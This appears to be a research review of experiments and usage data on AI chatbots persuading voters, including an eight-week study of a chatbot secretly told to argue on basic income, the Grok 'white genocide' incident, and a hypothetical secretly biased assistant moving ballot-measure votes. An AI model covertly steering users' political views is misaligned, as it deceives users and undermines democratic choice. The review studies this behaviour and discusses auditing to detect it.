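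In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) varied the stated party of the person arguing. In 2023, about 3,300 American and British partisans wrote about an issue that mattered to them, then read a counterargument by GPT-4, playing a social media user from their own party, from the other party or with no stated party. The user's party made no detectable difference to participants' final position or how certain they were, although they were more likely to attack the other party when the user belonged to it.

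That seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's results. Perhaps people already expect an opponent on social media to be partisan but expect ChatGPT to be neutral, so learning about its allegiance gives them a new reason to doubt it.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and describe their position. A chatbot then spoke as a member of their party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues compared the other combinations with the most familiar one, a member of the person's own party who agrees.

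After talking with a member of the other party who agreed with them, people felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and the difference between their feelings towards the two parties shrank by 5.3 points. They also thought the parties were about ten points closer on the issue. When a member of their own party disagreed with them, the difference in feelings shrank by 3.1 points, but mostly because people liked their own party less.

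Their own positions on the issue did not detectably change in any group. A conversation can therefore make people less hostile to the other party without detectably changing their views on the issue. In Lin and colleagues' US study, by contrast, chatbots slightly changed people's preferences between the candidates but not their feelings towards the parties.

Kim and colleagues designed the conversations to study feelings between partisans, so the lack of persuasion doesn't show that people's positions couldn't be changed. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against people's most polarised views, and those views became more moderate. The changes in feeling that Kim and colleagues found had mostly faded when they surveyed people again at least four weeks later, and almost all the differences between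 the groups had gone.

### Would the same warnings protect voters' choice of candidate?

These experiments indicate that people's perceptions of a chatbot's allegiance and intent can change how much it shifts their opinions on issues. But DiGiuseppe and Robison, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Orchinik and Rand did not measure whether their warnings affected people's choice of candidate.

The effect could be smaller for candidates, because a voter who hears a chatbot praise Kamala Harris for eight minutes can probably guess its purpose without a warning. It could also be larger, because a chatbot that promotes a candidate is openly taking a party's side, and a warning may lead voters to treat it as they would a canvasser.

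Testing whether a disclosure reduces persuasion in an American presidential race would take a large sample, because the effect is so small to begin with. Judging by the precision of Lin and colleagues' estimates, a similar experiment would need about 6,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that a disclosure had halved the effect. If the effect were as large as the one in Canada, about 1,600 people would be enough.

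## Persuasion in ordinary chatbot use and in real campaigns

In almost every AI experiment described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot. Outside a study, people mostly use chatbots for work, homework and everyday questions, so a chatbot can influence their politics only if politics comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested how much a chatbot can influence political views when it has to wait for an opportunity to do so.

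### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In the summer of 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot the researchers had built to work much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations. Users could also import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. After at least four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

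| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly argued against their view on universal basic income | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against their view on universal basic income |

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to bring up basic income when a conversation already touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation. The chatbot could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and had to leave it out if there was no natural opening. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

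Basic income was chosen for its low salience and its appeal in both parties, but also because it fits into conversations about work and money, which offer more openings than narrower subjects such as gun policy. Another reason was that an AI company might have a motive to promote it as a response to job losses from AI.

The stealth chatbot moved people by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale (interval 0 to 0.069), or about one point out of 100. The overt conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.41), or about 12 points. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

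The stealth effect just passed the one-sided significance test that the researchers had registered in advance, but the one-point shift on the yes-or-no question did not. The interval for that shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero or almost four points. None of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks found a detectable effect.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

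The stealth chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, it had raised the subject with just a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. But only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

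Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla estimated the chatbot's effect on the people it argued with by dividing the overall effect by the share of participants it reached. Kalla and Broockman had done the same for canvassers who found few voters at home. Velez and colleagues also looked at people whose conversations in the day before the final survey had given the chatbot an opening to argue.

| Who is included | Effect (standard deviations) |
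|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 |
| People the stealth chatbot argued with | 0.068 |
| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Everyone in the overt group, measured straight after the conversation | 0.36 |

The third figure is the least reliable, because the researchers had not planned that comparison and people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in it. But it suggests that part of the effect had faded by the time of the survey. People in the overt conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, so its effect had less time to fade. If a third of that effect lasted a month, as in the American presidential experiment, it would fall to about 0.12, less than twice the estimate for people the stealth chatbot argued with. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cancelled a second survey that would have measured this fading, because the effect in the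 first was so small.

The hidden arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in stealth conversations, compared with 212 in overt ones.

Secrecy probably wasn't the main obstacle. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. It was secretly instructed to argue to a random half that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot can therefore persuade people who haven't been told about its instructions, provided they are already discussing the subject. This test is thus a better guide than the main experiment to what might happen if voters asked a biased chatbot about a ballot measure.

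More exposure did not clearly lead to more persuasion. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This is a weak test because, if every conversation had the same small effect, the first group's views would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the second's, too small a difference for this experiment to detect.

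People with extreme views on basic income were no harder to persuade covertly than people near the middle. The overt conversation moved them slightly less, but that result is not statistically significant when people who started out neutral are excluded. Distance from the middle of a scale also measures how extreme a view is, not how strongly someone holds it.

The stealth chatbot moved opponents of basic income more than supporters (0.057 versus 0.022), while the overt conversation did the reverse (0.22 versus 0.42). The stealth result may therefore reflect delivery more than who was open to persuasion. The chatbot could work in arguments for basic income more easily, and raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for it and 1.8 when arguing against it.

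Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, but they tested only basic income. If they are right, the reason may be that polarised issues come up less often in everyday conversation, rather than that people resist arguments about them.

### What users noticed

A company could lose customers if people notice that its chatbot is using stealth persuasion. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and this soon made the news. The chatbot in the experiment was much subtler, but users still noticed the persuasion to some extent. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias.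 They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

These differences are small. The two groups also trusted the chatbot about equally and sent similar numbers of messages. But participants were paid to use it, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary customers would have left. They also knew from the start that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious than usual.

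Arguing more forcefully would probably make a chatbot less pleasant to use. The researchers used the overt instruction to generate a second reply to each of 437 messages that had led the stealth chatbot to mention basic income. A model trained to predict which answers users prefer rated the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs. A company that wanted more influence would therefore run a greater risk of annoying its users or being caught.

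### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

On the experimental platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. At ten conversations a week, an average user would raise abortion about once every five years. A chatbot that discussed abortion only when users raised it would rarely have a chance to change their views on it, however persuasive its arguments.

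Anthropic has published similar figures for Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day in November.

| Share of US conversations with Claude | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | About 10% |
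| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |

In about one in 10,000 conversations in September, people asked whom or what to vote for. They more often asked for facts that could help them decide, such as where candidates stood on an issue.

Other data use a narrower definition of politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a public Anthropic dataset covering April and May 2026 and found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states with primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. In a similar comparison for 210 topics, only two had a larger relative rise, so the increase is unlikely to be a coincidence.

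All these figures are shares of conversations, not people, so they can make political use look rarer than it is. Suppose the average user has ten conversations a week. If users ask for a voting recommendation in one conversation in 10,000, and nobody asks twice, then one user in 1,000 asks that week. If the average user had three conversations on Election Day, a 5% share could mean that as many as 15% of users asked something about the election. A voter needs advice on a ballot only once, so a brief surge just before the deadline could matter more than low use during the rest of the year.

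### Voters reached times effect per voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on the two steps in Zaller's model, receiving a message and accepting it. The number of votes a chatbot moves is the number of voters it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. Most experiments pay people to take part, so they measure only the effect.

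To measure reach, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk with a chatbot. One version offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. A version that offered no payment produced 55 conversations for about $200, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model.

Chen and colleagues then assumed that a conversation wins over 5% of the people who have it, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment on college tuition for immigrants. At that rate, each vote costs $74 with the unpaid adverts, $53 with the paid ones, and $48 if the campaign recruits people through the survey platform Prolific. They estimated the cost per vote with video adverts on YouTube at $100.

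To compare adverts with chatbots, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would cut the adverts' cost per vote from $100 to about $7. Using 1% is defensible, given how little adverts achieve in the field. But Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot keeps its full effect outside a survey, even though their own transcripts suggested that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than people on Prolific.

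These estimates also count a new supporter of a tuition policy, rather than of a candidate, as a "vote". In the American presidential experiment, each chatbot initially raised its candidate's share by roughly 1.5 percentage points. If a third of that effect lasts, a $3.68 conversation wins 0.005 votes, or about $740 per vote.

One of the framework's early findings is now out of date. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as adverts, and concluded that AI did not yet pose a much greater threat than existing methods. Their chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a conversation. In Chen, Kalla and Le's 2026 experiments, newer models wrote more than twice as much and clearly outperformed a video on the same tuition policy. Better models increase the effect on each voter, but don't by themselves get more people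 to start a conversation.

A hypothetical example shows how the two quantities combine. Four million people in one state vote in a presidential race and on a little-known ballot measure. A campaign shows an advert to two million of them, and 0.9% talk with its chatbot. A company also secretly biases its chatbot, which 1% of voters consult about the presidential race and 5% about the measure. In this example, the lasting effect is 0.5 percentage points for the presidential race and 3 points for the measure. That is about a third of the immediate effects in Lin and colleagues' experiments, if one point on the ballot measure's rating scale counts as one percentage point of votes.

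| Case | Voters reached | Lasting effect per voter | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, presidential race | 18,000 | 0.5 points | 90 |
| Campaign chatbot, ballot measure | 18,000 | 3 points | 540 |
| Biased assistant, presidential race | 40,000 | 0.5 points | 200 |
| Biased assistant, ballot measure | 200,000 | 3 points | 6,000 |

In the last two rows, the chatbot moves 30 times as many votes on the ballot measure as in the presidential race, because five times as many voters ask about the measure and the effect on each is six times as large. If all 6,000 voters moved on the measure would otherwise have voted the other way, the margin changes by 12,000 votes, or 0.3% of the total. On the same assumption, the presidential margin changes by 400 votes. George W. Bush carried Florida by 537 votes in 2000, so a change that size could matter in an extremely close race.

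The shares of voters who ask are invented, and the effects could easily be too high or too low. People who ask for advice may be more open to it than survey participants, but a biased answer may contain far less argument than a conversation designed to persuade. The example still shows that low familiarity can increase both the share of voters who ask and the effect of the answer, because people who know little about a contest have more reason to ask about it and less information to weigh against what they are told.

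### AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterms offer some support for that. According to Anthropic, users wanted help comparing the options or choosing one far more often in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters also have the least information about these contests, many of which have no party labels.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who used Claude to decide how to vote in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She was torn, and wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from reaching the general election. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Claude didn't need to change her political aims to influence her vote, because she supplied the aims and asked for a strategy, and both Bass and Raman were acceptable to her. We can learn little about this kind of influence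 from experiments that pit Harris against Trump.

Chatbot advice can also mislead voters when nobody intends it to. Shortly before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. According to a Pew Research Center survey cited in the article, about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them.

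Campaigns can also reach these voters indirectly, without building their own chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point to growing concern about *generative engine optimisation*, which means publishing material to influence the sources that chatbots draw on. They cite a July 2026 New York Times article on politicians' efforts to change what chatbots say about them. If it works, this solves the problem of reach, because the voter starts the conversation and may not know that a campaign helped shape the answer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think it could have a larger effect than their hidden instruction, but they did not test it.

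Deliberate misuse of Claude seems to have been uncommon. In September, about one in 50,000 conversations (0.002%) contained requests that broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity. That figure includes only misuse that Anthropic recognised on its own product, so it leaves out campaigns that run other models themselves.

A month after the election, there seems to be no published estimate of how many midterm votes chatbots changed. Anthropic and Free Systems counted conversations, which shows who might have been open to influence but not whether anyone voted differently. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign voters to different chatbots or answers, then measure how they voted.

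### Do people act on what they hear?

Even a lasting change of opinion matters to a campaign only if people act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots can get people to act in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. The control group talked with an AI about something non-political.

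| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the group behind the petition over another charity | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Amount of a bonus donated to the group | +£0.08 | Not tested |

Participants in the first experiment could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The chatbots increased the number of clicks by only 2.3, and the effect was no longer significant when a petition on child poverty was excluded. People may therefore be more willing to sign a petition than to make an effort for its cause.

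The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare, and the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

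In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to concentrate on information nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but made almost no difference to signing. In the second, the same instruction raised signing the least of any strategy, by 16.2 points over the control group. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, raised it by 23.7 points.

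Opinions may still influence action. Hackenburg and colleagues compared versions of the chatbot rather than individuals, so a person who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who had. In the American presidential experiment, chatbots similarly shifted preference among opponents and stated likelihood of voting among supporters.

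A chatbot might therefore help a campaign even when it hardly changes which candidate voters choose, because it could get supporters to act. Petition signing is an easy test of this, since people could sign straight after the conversation and signing took a minute or two. Voting can take much longer and may come weeks later. Lin and colleagues' results on turnout were also inconsistent outside the United States.

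### Rare conversations and close elections

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments, and mentions research in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to donate. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. The stealth experiment and the response to Chen and colleagues' adverts both support his argument. It is also supported by the fact that people who discuss politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged, since, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out, engaged people's opinions are usually harder to change.

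His argument is strongest for a campaign that has to find an audience. A company whose chatbot already has millions of users does not have to find one, and even a tiny average effect would apply to all of them. If a million voters in a state used the same chatbot, and it secretly moved their support for an obscure ballot measure by one percentage point, as estimated in the stealth experiment, that would be 10,000 votes. This estimate already includes the many people who never heard an argument, so it doesn't need to be reduced again for limited reach. However, it is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and it comes from people who were paid to use the chatbot often and encouraged to discuss economics.

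Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla say that effects of this size could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use AI more. A reader commenting on Free Systems' analysis adds that voters tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may influence them more than information that researchers choose to show them. The Bayesian account would predict this. The reader's comment also weakens the point about engaged voters, because someone who follows national politics closely may still know nothing about the candidates for county judge.

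Outsiders could detect a biased chatbot without knowing its instructions. Covert persuasion has to appear in its answers, so auditors can ask it the same questions regularly and look for changes. This should work well for famous candidates and national issues, where there are few enough questions to check. It would be much harder for the thousands of local contests, each with its own candidates and measures, where voters most often ask a chatbot to help them decide.
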